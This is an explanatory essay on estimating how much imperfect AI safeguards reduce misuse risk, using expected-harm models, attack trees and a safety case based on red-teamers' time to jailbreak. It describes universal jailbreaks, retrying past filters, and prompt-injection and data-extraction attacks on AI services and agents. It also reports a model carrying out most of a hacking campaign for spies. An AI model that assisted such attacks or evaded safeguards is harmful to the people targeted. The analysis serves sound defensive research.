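# How much do imperfect AI safeguards reduce the risk of misuse?

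## What it means for an imperfect safeguard to reduce risk

Misuse of AI is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause serious harm, for example by breaking into a power company's network or making a biological weapon. The companies that develop the most capable models try to prevent it with safeguards such as filtering, monitoring users, training models to refuse harmful requests, and limiting who gets access. All of these sometimes fail. Developers and governments still have to decide which models to release and with what safeguards, so they need to estimate how much risk an imperfect safeguard removes. They can't do this from test results alone. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests in a test may cut the risk of misuse by 90%, by 9% or by almost nothing, depending on who sends the requests, what they do after a refusal and what they could have done without the model.

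Misuse of this kind already happens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign, disclosed by the AI developer Anthropic in late 2025, in which suspected state-sponsored spies used the company's coding tool to try to break into about thirty organisations. The model carried out most of the operation on its own. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting similar campaigns by criminal groups and hacktivists.

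### The main kinds of safeguard

Developers can intervene first by filtering the training data. Removing texts on weapons development, for example, produces a model that knows less about the subject. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the biology papers that teach a model about weapons also teach it to help with vaccines, and that a model can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material. Refusal training comes later and teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. It doesn't remove the underlying ability, so a user may still reach it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards.

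Other safeguards operate outside the model. Classifiers are AI systems that screen requests and answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a set-up in which an input classifier rejects harmful requests before they reach the model, and an output classifier reads the request and answer together and blocks the answer if it looks dangerous. Monitoring tracks users over time. The developer suspends, then warns, then bans anyone who keeps sending suspicious requests, and in egregious cases reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Access limits reserve the riskiest abilities for people the developer has vetted, such as medical researchers who work on pathogens.

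An August 2026 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, covers mostly the same measures and adds testing models before release. Testing can reduce misuse only indirectly, by informing decisions about whether and how to release a model. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), groups the measures by function. System safeguards prevent people who have access to a model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards prevent potential misusers from accessing the model at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two types effective as new jailbreaks appear.

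On how good these measures are, the nearest thing to a common position is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They call technical safeguards "useful but imperfect". Content filters, in their judgment, are very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, yet remain vulnerable to some attacks. Attacks on safeguards in general succeed less often than they did, and still succeed at a high rate. AISI gave a similarly mixed picture in December 2025. Its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, though for some models and some kinds of request the search was taking experts longer. (A universal jailbreak is a reusable one that works on most harmful requests in a domain; each study sets its own threshold.)

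Because single safeguards fail, Bengio and colleagues expect that preventing some harms may take several layers of them. A filter or monitor may then still catch a request that gets past refusal training. Developers have adopted this approach, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes "defense in depth across the model lifecycle". There is broad agreement on layering, but no one who shares it gives a figure for how much risk the layers remove. Bengio and colleagues list the limited evidence on how safeguards perform in real use among the main difficulties for policymakers.

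### The basic formula

Risk here means expected harm, the average one would see if the same year could run many times over. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate it for each type of attack as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If criminals attempt one type of ransomware attack 200 times a year, 5% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $2 million, the expected harm is $20 million a year. The total expected harm is the sum over all types of attack. An AI model can raise the number of attempts, the success rate or the cost per success, and a safeguard reduces risk only if it lowers at least one of them.

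Refusal training, classifiers and data removal mainly lower the chance of success, because an attacker who gets no help from the model has to manage by other means. Bans and identity checks also reduce the number of attempts, since they shut people out before they finish or before they start, and the prospect of being reported to the police may deter some people entirely. Hardly any of the developer's own safeguards reduce the damage per success, which depends mostly on the rest of society. Clymer and colleagues mention hardening critical infrastructure and quickly repairing software flaws, which can lower either the damage or the chance of success.

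Modellers have some choice over which factor a safeguard affects. Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed and assume that safeguards reduce risk only by using up attackers' time. An attacker who spends weeks getting past filters has less time for the attack itself. Anterola and colleagues hold the damage fixed and let AI raise the number of attempts and, for some attackers, the chance of success. They represent access limits by a single multiplier on the harm. The multiplier is 1 for an AI model that the public can use through the developer's own service and lower for one that only vetted users can reach. It can exceed 1 for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

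Multiplying the factors can also mislead, because a change in one can change the others. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected that the number of attacks might soar once an attack became very profitable, and that defenders who lose enough money will improve their defences. If so, a safeguard that halves an attack's chance of success could cut the harm by more than half, because fewer criminals would find the attack worth trying, or by less than half, because potential victims would spend less on protecting themselves.

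### Block rate, added risk and total risk

Baseline risk is the expected harm if the AI model were not available. It is rarely zero, because people broke into computers long before chatbots existed and can also use other models. Added risk is the expected harm with the model available, minus the baseline risk. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains once the safeguards are in place.

Clymer and colleagues compare three versions of the world: one without the model, one with the model unguarded and one with the model behind its safeguards. With R for the expected harm in each, the safeguards remove R(unguarded) − R(guarded). One can state that amount as a share of two different things:

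cut in added risk = [R(unguarded) − R(guarded)] ÷ [R(unguarded) − R(no model)]

cut in total risk = [R(unguarded) − R(guarded)] ÷ R(unguarded)

A third quantity is the block rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that a safeguard stops in a test. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the three quantities can differ. In every row, the filter has a block rate of 90%, and expected harm with the unguarded model would be 100 units a year.

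| Situation | Harm without the model | Harm with the filter in place | Cut in added risk | Cut in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody could do the harm without the model | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Attackers have other tools that serve almost as well | 90 | 91 | 90% | 9% |
| Attackers have such tools, and most of them retry until the filter lets them through | 90 | 99 | 10% | 1% |

When attackers have good alternatives, a safeguard can cut the risk a model adds by 90% and total risk by 9%, so a developer who cites the first figure and a critic who cites the second can both be right. A company deciding whether to release its own model has most reason to look at the added risk, while a government that wants fewer successful attacks next year will care more about the total.

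The block rate is an unreliable guide to risk mainly because attackers can retry. If a filter blocks 90% of requests and each try is independent, an attacker with ten tries has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Measured results are similar. The second update to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) examined prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. Based on developers' figures, it put the success rate at about half when the attacker has ten tries. If the tries were independent, a block rate of about 93% per try would produce that result, and 93% would look excellent in a test that allowed only one try per attack.

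Repetition can also make a safeguard more effective. Suppose an attack needs five separate answers from the model and the developer bans the user at the first blocked request. Against the same 90% filter, the attacker would get all five answers once in 100,000 attempts, though he could try again by opening a new account. Whether the attacker is penalised for a failed attempt may matter more than the block rate.

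A block rate also gives every attacker equal weight, regardless of how much harm each would do. If 95 amateurs would each do 1 unit of harm and five professionals would each do 100, a filter that stops every amateur and no professional stops 95% of the attackers but prevents only 16% of the harm. For Anterola and colleagues, the decisive empirical question is therefore whether safeguards reduce access for the kinds of attacker who account for most of the expected harm.

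Anterola and colleagues use illustrative assumptions to show the sizes involved. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then consider a model that can carry out a network intrusion from beginning to end. For the added harm to stay below $1 billion a year, effective access to the model would have to fall to about 1.5% of what a public release allows, which implies that a public release would add about $67 billion a year in harm. A safeguard that removed 90% of this added harm would prevent about $60 billion a year and cut total harm from cybercrime by roughly 11%, but the remaining added harm would still be nearly seven times the $1 billion benchmark. They stress that the 1.5% is a target for auditors to check, not evidence that any existing safeguard reaches it.

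Figures for monitoring need similar care. Zhang and colleagues describe a technique in which Claude Fable 5 assesses each conversation for signs of misuse right after it answers. It flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because these percentages are measured against another classifier, they leave out misuse that both miss. A flag also comes after the answer, so how much harm it prevents depends on how quickly the developer acts and how much the user has already obtained. Zhang and colleagues say the technique revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. That is probably better evidence of its value than the percentages, though it does not measure harm avoided either.

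For a developer considering another safeguard, the useful number is its marginal risk reduction, which is how much it would lower expected harm given the safeguards already in place. A new filter can have a high block rate but a marginal risk reduction of zero if an older filter already catches everything it blocks. Measuring this requires tests with and without the safeguard. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues for testing models both before and after developers apply their safeguards, partly because a model may appear safe only because it lacks ability, which leaves it unclear whether the safeguards would hold on a more capable successor.

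Companies use the similar phrase "marginal risk" for a different quantity, the risk a model adds beyond that of competitors' models. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, indicate in their safety frameworks that they consider risk in this relative sense. When a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, the marginal risk of a company's own model falls, although nobody is safer. The company might then relax its own safeguards. Bengio and colleagues, who discuss marginal risk in connection with open-weight models, warn that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one over time.

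Researchers who accept these distinctions can still disagree about what to do with them. Some think that developers can estimate the reduction in risk well enough to act on it. Clymer and colleagues concede that the inputs to their model are highly uncertain, but hold that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Others think that partial safeguards, and the percentages reported for them, mislead people into treating dangerous AI models as safe.

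## The case for modelling the attacker's paths

A filter's effect on risk depends on what attackers do after a refusal, so a developer who decides whether to pay for one has already guessed what they will do. Modellers want people to write that guess down step by step, with numbers that others can dispute.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts to argue that much of the benefit of such a model comes before anyone has put numbers in it. The builders have to state their assumptions, and they soon find out which ones rest on no evidence. They also find the bottlenecks, the steps at which most attackers fail. Once the models have numbers, two of them may give very different estimates of the damage to expect each year and still rank safeguard A above safeguard B. A developer with a limited budget may need only that ranking.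 Several members of the group build such models themselves, so they could be expected to see value in them, but most of their paper lists what the field can't yet do.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, add that published estimates let experts pinpoint where they disagree, which is hard when one calls a danger "serious" and another calls it "moderate". They also object to most developers' current practice of testing a model for a dangerous ability and adding safeguards once its score passes a threshold. No one measures the risk itself, so no one can tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

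The approach comes from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor safety that broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This works when engineers can list the ways a plant might fail. An attacker is harder to model than equipment because he looks for another route when a safeguard blocks the first.

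### Trees, graphs and networks

Computer security has its own version, the attack tree, for which Murray and colleagues cite a 1999 article by the security specialist Bruce Schneier. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below divide it into smaller tasks. In some groups of tasks the attacker must complete every one, while in others any one is enough. To black out a town, for example, an attacker has to get into the power company's office network, cross from there into the control system and then open the breakers. He can get into the office network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a flaw in the company's software.

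For steps that must all succeed, one multiplies their chances, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps worked:

chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

For two alternatives that the attacker can try in turn, he fails only if both fail. If they are independent, with chances a and b:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Anterola and colleagues use both formulas in their model of network intrusions. Murray and colleagues add a case in which the attacker can try only one of the alternatives, so his chance of success is that of the one he picks.

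Suppose that tricking an employee works 30% of the time, exploiting the software flaw works 40% of the time, and each of the two later steps works 50% of the time. An attacker who can try both ways in has a 58% chance of getting into the office network and a 14.5% chance of blacking out the town. If the company fixes the flaw completely, his chance of causing a blackout falls to 7.5%, because he can still trick an employee. If the company instead halves his chance of crossing into the control system, his chance of causing a blackout falls to 7.25%. Halving the success rate of a step that every attacker must take does slightly more good here than closing one of two ways in. Someone who compared only how well each measure worked in a test, 100% against 50%, would have chosen to fix the flaw.

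*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern in an attack tree for a personal AI agent that handles a small company's email. A malicious customer tries to make the agent leak other customers' records, which requires both manipulating the agent and getting the data out. (This is an attack on someone's AI agent, not misuse of a model by its user, but the logic of the tree is the same.) *MATRA* rates each route's likelihood, takes the easiest route for each task, and uses the harder task's likelihood for the whole attack. It then combines this with the severity of the harm. Without extra controls, the scenario scores 9, or "very high". Running the agent's commands in a sealed-off environment closes one way of getting data out, but the score stays at 9 because others remain open. Adding limits on whom the agent can email and what its messages can contain lowers it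 to 3.

The scores come from expert judgment on coarse scales, so they show the structure of the problem better than its size. The scoring rule also gives a safeguard no credit until the last easy route is closed, so the sealed-off environment earned no credit on its own, and the two later controls would have earned none without it. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend looking at all the open routes, not just the easiest one.

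Trees become unwieldy when the same step serves several attacks. An attack graph lets paths share steps, and software can draw one automatically. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. In a state graph, each node is a condition of the entire network, so a network with 20 exploitable flaws could need about a million nodes (2 to the power of 20). In an attribute graph, each node is a single fact, such as a flaw or something an attacker gains by exploiting it, which keeps the graph manageable. MulVAL, an open-source tool, builds attribute graphs. The user enters facts about the network and rules about what an attacker can do when certain facts hold, and the tool works out the attack paths. *ATAG* extends MulVAL to applications made of several AI agents. When used on a trip planner and an automatic email responder, the extended tool produced multi-step paths that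 ended in stolen data or misled users. The graph shows which paths exist, but someone still has to estimate how likely an attacker is to complete them.

Bayesian networks, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl formalised, deal with likelihood. Each node represents an uncertain event or quantity, and arrows show which nodes affect which. Security researchers have combined the two ideas in Bayesian attack graphs, which attach conditional probabilities to the steps of an attack.

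The probability of passing each step should be conditional on having passed the earlier ones. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. The true figure is 41%, because most of the people who pass the first step are skilled and usually pass the second as well. A Bayesian network can account for this by including skill as a node. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models of AI risk assume independence, which they think is rarely justified. One reason people make this assumption is that modelling the relationships takes more work, since a model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten has 45. Standard Bayesian networks also can't contain loops,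 so they are poorly suited to representing attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### What a filter is worth when attackers have a fallback

Suppose an AI model gives attackers a 20% chance of success if they can use it freely, and a filter stops 90% of them. If those it stops have no other way to proceed, the filter cuts the overall chance of success by 90%, from 20% to 2% (10% of attackers, each with a 20% chance).

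Now give the blocked attackers a fallback route, such as another AI model or a manual method, with a 10% chance of success. One attacker in ten still gets through the filter and has a 20% chance, and the other nine have a 10% chance:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11%

The filter works as well as before, but it now cuts the risk by 45%. If the fallback gives the attacker an 18% chance of success, the overall chance is 18.2%, and the filter cuts the risk by 9%. The section on what attackers do when a safeguard stops them reviews the evidence on how good real fallbacks are.

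A second safeguard complicates the analysis further. For example, attackers might still have the 10% fallback, but all of them must also pass a physical check late in the attack. This check halves the chance of success on both routes.

| Safeguards in place | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Filter only | 11% |
| Check only | 10% |
| Filter and check | 5.5% |

The check removes 10 percentage points if it is the only safeguard, but only 5.5 if the filter is already there. The filter removes 9 points alone and 4.5 if the check is already there. Together they remove 14.5 points, well short of the 19 one gets by adding what each removes alone. To divide the 14.5 fairly, one can average each safeguard's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. This credits the filter with 6.75 points and the check with 7.75. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.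 It works for any number of safeguards, though the number of orders grows quickly.

The filter's value could therefore be 9, 4.5 or 6.75 points. A developer with no other safeguards should use 9 when deciding whether to install the filter. If the check already exists and the developer controls only the filter, they should use 4.5. The average, 6.75, suits neither decision and is better for explaining afterwards how much each safeguard contributed to a joint reduction.

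Safeguards can also strengthen each other. Suppose the check halves the chance of success only on the fallback route, from 10% to 5%. It then lowers the overall chance from 11% to 6.5% if the filter is in place, but has no effect without the filter, because attackers use the AI model instead of the fallback route. The check also makes the filter more effective. The filter now lowers the overall chance by 13.5 percentage points instead of 9, because the attackers it turns away have a worse alternative. A company could therefore make its filter more valuable without changing it, for instance by helping to secure the targets that people attack by older methods.

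The example also casts doubt on the claim that models can agree on a ranking even when they disagree on totals. With no fallback, the filter alone removes 18 points and the original check removes 10. With a 10% fallback, the filter removes only 9 points, while the check still removes 10. The order switches when the fallback is worth a little under 9%. Two modellers who both forgot the fallback would agree on the ranking and both be wrong. A modeller would reply that the arithmetic is still useful, because it narrows a vague argument about whether filters work to the question of whether the fallback is worth more or less than 9%, which can be investigated.

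### A model of nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray and colleagues, from the research organisation SaferAI and several other institutions, have built one of the most detailed attempts to do this for AI and hacking. They began by choosing scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and method. The attackers range from lone amateurs who send fraudulent emails to the most capable state spies. They kept nine of the many possible combinations, favouring attacks that have been common in the past and dropping those that were unrealistic or in which they didn't expect AI to give attackers noticeable help.

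For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. This is the basic formula for expected harm, with the number of attempts split into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. To estimate the chance of success, they use MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. They treat each relevant tactic as a step that the attacker passes or fails, and an attempt succeeds only if he passes them all.

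They considered full attack trees and rejected them. A tree has to describe a particular network, and no single network can represent the variety of real victims. Data at that level of detail is also scarce. A realistic tree has so many branches that experts might never finish estimating them, and a model with that many poorly supported numbers could fit its few data points well and still be wrong. These are good practical reasons, but the simplified model has only one path from start to finish, apart from some alternatives within a single tactic. This is a drawback because, as the worked example shows, a safeguard's value depends heavily on the paths around it.

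Next came the baseline, the level of harm with little or no help from AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal a victim's data, encrypt the files and demand money, the estimates look like this:

| Step | Best estimate of success | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
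| Find valuable systems and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gather the data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt the victim's files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the best estimates for each step gives a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds. If ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, and each success does about $0.8 million of damage, the expected harm is $102 million a year. The chance of success would be 0.1% if every step were at the bottom of its range and 43% if every step were at the top. Neither extreme is likely unless the estimates all err in the same direction.

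The figure of 200 attacks a year is an example of what modellers mean by exposing assumptions. Murray and colleagues calculated that a ten-person group has enough working hours for about 150 attacks. Reasoning backwards from the number of successful attacks per criminal, they got 350. A third calculation, based on how often a group would need a payout to stay motivated, gave 400. They settled on 200, giving most weight to the working hours. This estimate is easy to criticise, but a reader who disagrees with it can change the number and see how the results change.

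They also checked the baseline against outside evidence. Scaled up to all the criminals they believe work in ransomware, their estimates imply about $600 million a year in ransom payments. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the 2024 total at $813 million. The two figures are reasonably close, though that could be because several errors cancel out.

### From test scores to estimated harm

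Estimating how much AI changes these numbers was harder. To tie their estimates to something measurable, Murray and colleagues chose two public tests of AI hacking ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks in each test by difficulty, then asked experts questions such as "If attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to this one, how often would they get into the network?"

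Nine cybersecurity experts each gave 50 estimates for the ransomware scenario, with ranges and reasons, then discussed them with each other and revised them. Doing the same for all nine scenarios would have taken thousands of estimates, so for the other eight the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, play five invented experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

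Some of the model's links between test results and harm are weak. It ties ransom size to Cybench, on the reasoning that the test's cryptography puzzles indicate how well an attacker could encrypt files, which might affect the negotiation. Murray and colleagues admit that ransoms probably have little to do with either test. Neither test measures the ability to trick people, which is central to email fraud, the scenario with the largest estimated effect from the AI of 2025.

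To combine the experts' answers, the researchers turn each one into a probability distribution and arrange the distributions in a Bayesian network, with the test scores at the root. A higher score can therefore raise the estimates for several steps at once, which captures some of the dependence between the steps. A computer then picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times (100,000 in the published table for ransomware) to produce a distribution of possible annual losses.

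The team compared three situations: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI that solves every task in both tests. AI has improved a good deal since then, so the third situation is probably now closer to reality than the second. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of 2025 than with no useful AI, and it generally rose further with the more capable AI. This evidence is weakened by the choice of scenarios, because the team selected ones in which it expected AI to help.

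In some scenarios most of the increase came from a higher chance of success, and in others from more attackers or greater damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Of the tactics, AI helped most with running malicious code, getting into networks and the final damaging step, though this varied a lot between scenarios. The variation suggests that no one type of help is worth blocking above all others.

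In the remaining two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected harm fell. The AI estimators' stated reason was that clumsy tools would slow down skilled hackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline estimates had long upper tails, meaning a small chance of very high values, and the AI estimators often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. That lowers the average even if nothing about the attack has changed.

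Human and AI estimators both assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. The AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the estimates are multiplied together, these gaps compound, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in harm was in places more than ten times as large. The AI estimators also agreed with each other more than the humans did, and sometimes predicted less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense given how the team had worded the question. If the pattern holds elsewhere and the human experts were nearer the truth, the eight scenarios that rely on AI estimates understate the harm. However, it is disputed whether experts can supply such numbers at all.

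In almost every scenario, uncertainty grew with the ability of the AI. For the AI of 2025, the most likely estimate was 12 ransomware groups, with a range from about 4 to 58. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and suggest using them for comparisons, such as which problem to tackle first. Even these comparisons lack an outside check, because ransom payments can test only the baseline and nobody has a record of attacks with and without AI. Jackson and colleagues propose testing parts of a risk model instead, for instance by giving novices unrestricted access to an AI, setting them a hacking challenge and comparing the results with the model's estimates.

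### Where a safeguard would enter

Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out of their model. They assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting past the safeguards or by using an altered open-weight model. They justify this by noting that even the leading models could still be jailbroken. Their figures therefore cover a world without AI and a world with unguarded AI, but not the world with safeguards that a developer wants to know about. They suggest that a later version could multiply the harm by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access.

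It matters what one multiplies. If the factor applied to the whole annual loss, a perfect filter would put an end to ransomware, which existed long before AI could help with it. The calculation has to include what the excluded attackers do:

expected harm = a × harm with the AI + (1 − a) × harm with the best fallback

where a is the share of attackers who get access. What follows is an illustration and not a result from the study. Start with the $102 million baseline, suppose that unguarded AI would double it to $204 million, and suppose that a filter leaves 10% of attackers with access. If the others go back to working without AI, the expected harm is $112 million, and the filter has removed 90% of the added risk. If they switch to another AI that adds half as much harm, the figure is $158 million, and the filter has removed 45%.

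A safeguard might also deny help with only one step. In the ransomware scenario, the AI estimators thought that attackers with the AI of 2025 would most likely run malicious code successfully 61% of the time, up from 50%, and get into the network 66% of the time, up from 60%. On those estimates, denying help with running code would cut the chance of a successful attack by about 18%, and denying help with getting in would cut it by about 9%. Modellers promise this kind of guidance, but it depends on choices that are easy to miss. In this model, denying help with gathering data would have almost no effect, because the team didn't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

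Other modellers do include safeguards. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), an earlier white paper by some of the people behind the workshop, proposes a Bayesian network in which protective measures are nodes. One could then change a safeguard and trace its effect on the final risk. But a value for *a* would soon be out of date, because attackers learn and developers repair weaknesses. Most current models describe a single point in time, and Jackson and colleagues doubt that the field has the resources to keep them up to date.

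### Putting a price on each control

Businesses already estimate their losses from hacking in money. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe a leading method called FAIR, which breaks a cyber risk into measurable factors and simulates the annual loss, so that a company can treat it like any other business risk. Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, did something similar for individual safeguards on an AI system, using the results of actual attacks instead of experts' guesses about how likely attacks are to succeed. Their study, like the email agent case, concerns attacks on an AI system.

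They built a question-answering service around a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model, and gave it a store of 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. An automated tool then ran five types of attack against the service, including attempts to extract the personal data and to override the system's instructions. They repeated the attacks with each of three controls. Access control stopped the model from accessing the personal data. Redaction removed names and other identifying details from documents before the model read them. An output filter checked answers before the user saw them.

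To turn counts into probabilities, they used Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of success as (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2) after s successes in n attempts. All 50 attempts to extract personal data from the unprotected system succeeded, which gives 98%. With access control, none did, which gives 2%. An estimate above zero is sensible given the small number of trials. They then simulated each type of attack 10,000 times. For each simulated attack that succeeded, they drew a loss from a range based on an IBM report on the cost of data breaches. For personal data, the range was $5,000 to $500,000. The return on a control is the fall in expected loss divided by the control's cost, which they set at $30,000 for each of the three.

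| System | Expected loss | Return per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| No control | $313,712 | |
| Access control | $18,966 | $9.83 |
| Redaction | $134,425 | $5.97 |
| Output filter | $312,256 | $0.05 |

The method is clear and easy to repeat, but the figures need careful reading. Access control did so well partly because Moulton and colleagues modelled it as making the personal data unavailable to every request, which left nothing to steal. The result does not include the effect on legitimate users who need the data. The output filter's five cents almost certainly come from random variation in the simulated losses, since four types of attack succeeded exactly as often with the filter on and the fifth succeeded slightly more often. The filter result also applies to only one configuration of one filter on one small model. All three controls are assumed to cost the same, so ranking them by return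 is the same as ranking them by loss avoided, and real prices could change the order.

Moulton and colleagues tested each control only on its own. The savings from access control and redaction add up to about $474,000, which is more than the $314,000 expected loss without any controls. Once access control is in place, only $18,966 of expected loss remains, so redaction could return at most 63 cents per dollar spent, compared with $5.97 when used alone. It would actually return much less, because most of the remaining loss comes from attacks that redaction does little to stop.

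## The case for measuring how long safeguards hold attackers up

An attack-path model requires an estimate of the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and that share depends on how long they keep trying. AISI's testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, so the share is probably close to 100% for skilled people with unlimited time. Because most attackers have limited time, Clymer and colleagues (from AISI, Redwood Research and elsewhere) measure safeguards by how much time an attacker needs to get past them, and use that to estimate how many attackers would give up before succeeding.

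Measuring how long safeguards delay attackers has two advantages over measuring a block rate. It accounts for retries, because each failed attempt takes time. It also measures filters, bans and identity checks in the same unit, so a developer can compare them or add them together.

The proposal, published in May 2025, is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The writer starts with one broad claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check. The broad claim here is that an AI assistant with its safeguards adds no more than a set amount of expected harm. It rests on several smaller claims: that the assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one particular path, that the tests don't overstate how well the safeguards work, that the developer will react in time if risk rises, and that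 the safeguards will stay in place.

The example assumes a hypothetical developer and attackers who have little experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Professional criminals and state spies, who may well cause most of the damage from hacking, would need a separate case.

The safety case builds on AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published that February, which recommends five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, then lists the safeguards it plans to use. It gathers evidence that they are good enough, with outsiders either collecting the evidence or checking it. It plans regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why. The steps don't define "good enough". If testers take nine hours to find a jailbreak, for example, someone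 still has to work out how much risk that implies. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduced the safety case, addresses the questions of what developers should measure and what threshold on that measure corresponds to a given level of risk.

### From testers' hours to a cost curve

To start the measurement, experts write a list of harmful requests covering each stage of the path to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. They keep the list from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to the test.

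Testers then try to get the answers out of the guarded assistant. Clymer and colleagues would hire contractors with a record of breaking safeguards and also run a public bounty programme. The contractors earn a bonus for succeeding, hold no shares in the company, and lose their place if they do much worse than the others. They may use anything a novice could, including other AI models and jailbreaks that are for sale. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer, and plots how many requests each tester had fulfilled after each hour of effort. The testers' skill and incentives should make them better at this than real novices, so their times should underestimate how long a novice would need.

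Account bans need a separate test. If the developer actually banned testers, they would spend less of their time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. So the developer tells testers each time it would have banned them, adds a time penalty, and lets them continue. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for methods the team can't legally try.

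Suppose a tester fulfils 40 requests in 34 hours and would have lost his account five times. If each new account takes six hours to get, his total is 64 hours, or 1.6 hours per request.

Repairs to the safeguards also complicate the test. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A real attacker has other work to do between questions and might use only three answers a day, so a jailbreak could stop working before he got much out of it. A tester with the same jailbreak could go through the whole list of requests in one sitting. To correct for this, the developer also repairs the safeguards during the test whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests. The correction is fair only if the developer would notice a real attacker's jailbreak as quickly as a tester's, which is doubtful if the attacker keeps it to himself.

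### From the cost curve to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues use the basic formula for expected harm, R, with the chance of success averaged over attackers who invest different amounts of time:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, where an attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks on the project, and *D* is the expected damage per success. The function f(t) gives the proportion of attackers who invest about *t* days before stopping, and p(t) is the chance that someone who invests *t* days succeeds. The integral weights each chance by the proportion of attackers who invest that long, which gives the average chance of success across all attackers.

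The three versions of the world compared earlier share the same *a*, *D* and f(t) but have different success curves: p_none without the assistant, p_unguarded with the assistant unguarded and p_guarded with its safeguards in place. (The paper's printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the unguarded curve. This must be a slip, because it would mean that an unguarded assistant adds no risk, and the paper defines a separate no-AI curve, which belongs there.)

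Experts estimate p_none, and they estimate p_unguarded with the help of tests of the model's dangerous abilities. Nobody estimates p_guarded directly. It comes from shifting the unguarded curve by the time that attackers lose to the safeguards:

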